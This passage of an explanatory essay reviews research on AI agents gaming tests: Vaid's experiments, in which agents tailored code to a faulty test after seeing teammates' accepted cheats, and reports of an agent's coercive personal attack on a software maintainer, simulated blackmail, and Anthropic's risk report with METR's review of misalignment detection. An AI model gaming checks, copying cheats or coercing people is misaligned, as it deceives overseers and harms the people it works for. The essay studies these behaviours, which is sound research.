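In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test. Agents that could not finish honestly were supposed to stop and explain why. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated.

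Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's previous submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These agents all ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the effect varied among other models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

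This looks more like conformity than psychopathy. Most of the agents kept the rule until they saw a colleague break it and get away with it, and other agents' disapproval also influenced them. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

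The habit was also less stable than a personality trait such as a psychopath's callousness. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 per cent.

However, conformity can't be the whole explanation. Some agents worked alone, with no colleague to imitate, but read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated. They behaved like the reward-seeking models that consider what their grader will accept. But agents also cheated after seeing cheats that didn't win approval. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that the record taught agents a method. Every honest solution failed the faulty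 test, and the cheat showed them code that passed.

A rule against tailoring code to a test depends on the person who set the task, who could cancel it, so in Turiel's terms it is closer to a convention than to a moral rule. Many of Vaid's agents seem to have taken the accepted label as permission to break it. One wrote that the team's records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". A better test of psychopathy would use a rule against hurting someone and check whether agents copied a teammate's cruelty in the same way when it was labelled as accepted.

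Some agents object when others cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, in which one found a flaw in the grader and others learned the trick from a shared library. According to tbreak, about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking the fake proofs, warning the others and filing complaints, though they could not stop the cheating. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents already looking for a shortcut may be the most influenced by others' cheating. In a real case it discusses, agents shared exploits on a message board that they would probably not have found unless they were already exploring ways to cheat.

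### Systems in use

All the blackmail happened in simulations. Real cases of misconduct exist, but they are harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained open-source software, after he rejected its code. They describe this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind, which is similar to blackmail.

The number of such cases found depends on how hard people look and what they look for. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. But it was looking for signs that a model had reached the internet, so the results are little evidence about lies or threats. The transcripts also came largely from Anthropic's testing and training, not customers' conversations.

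Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, concluded that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models was low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

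METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

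METR's reasoning weakens the case for trusting a model because it has behaved well in use. In March, METR (2026) had based some of its confidence in an earlier Claude model on weeks of public use without a major incident. But a model that cannot carry out a serious harmful plan without getting caught will have a clean record whether or not it has anything like a conscience. If low ability is the main reason for the low risk, the risk will grow as models become more capable, unless their character or safeguards also improve.
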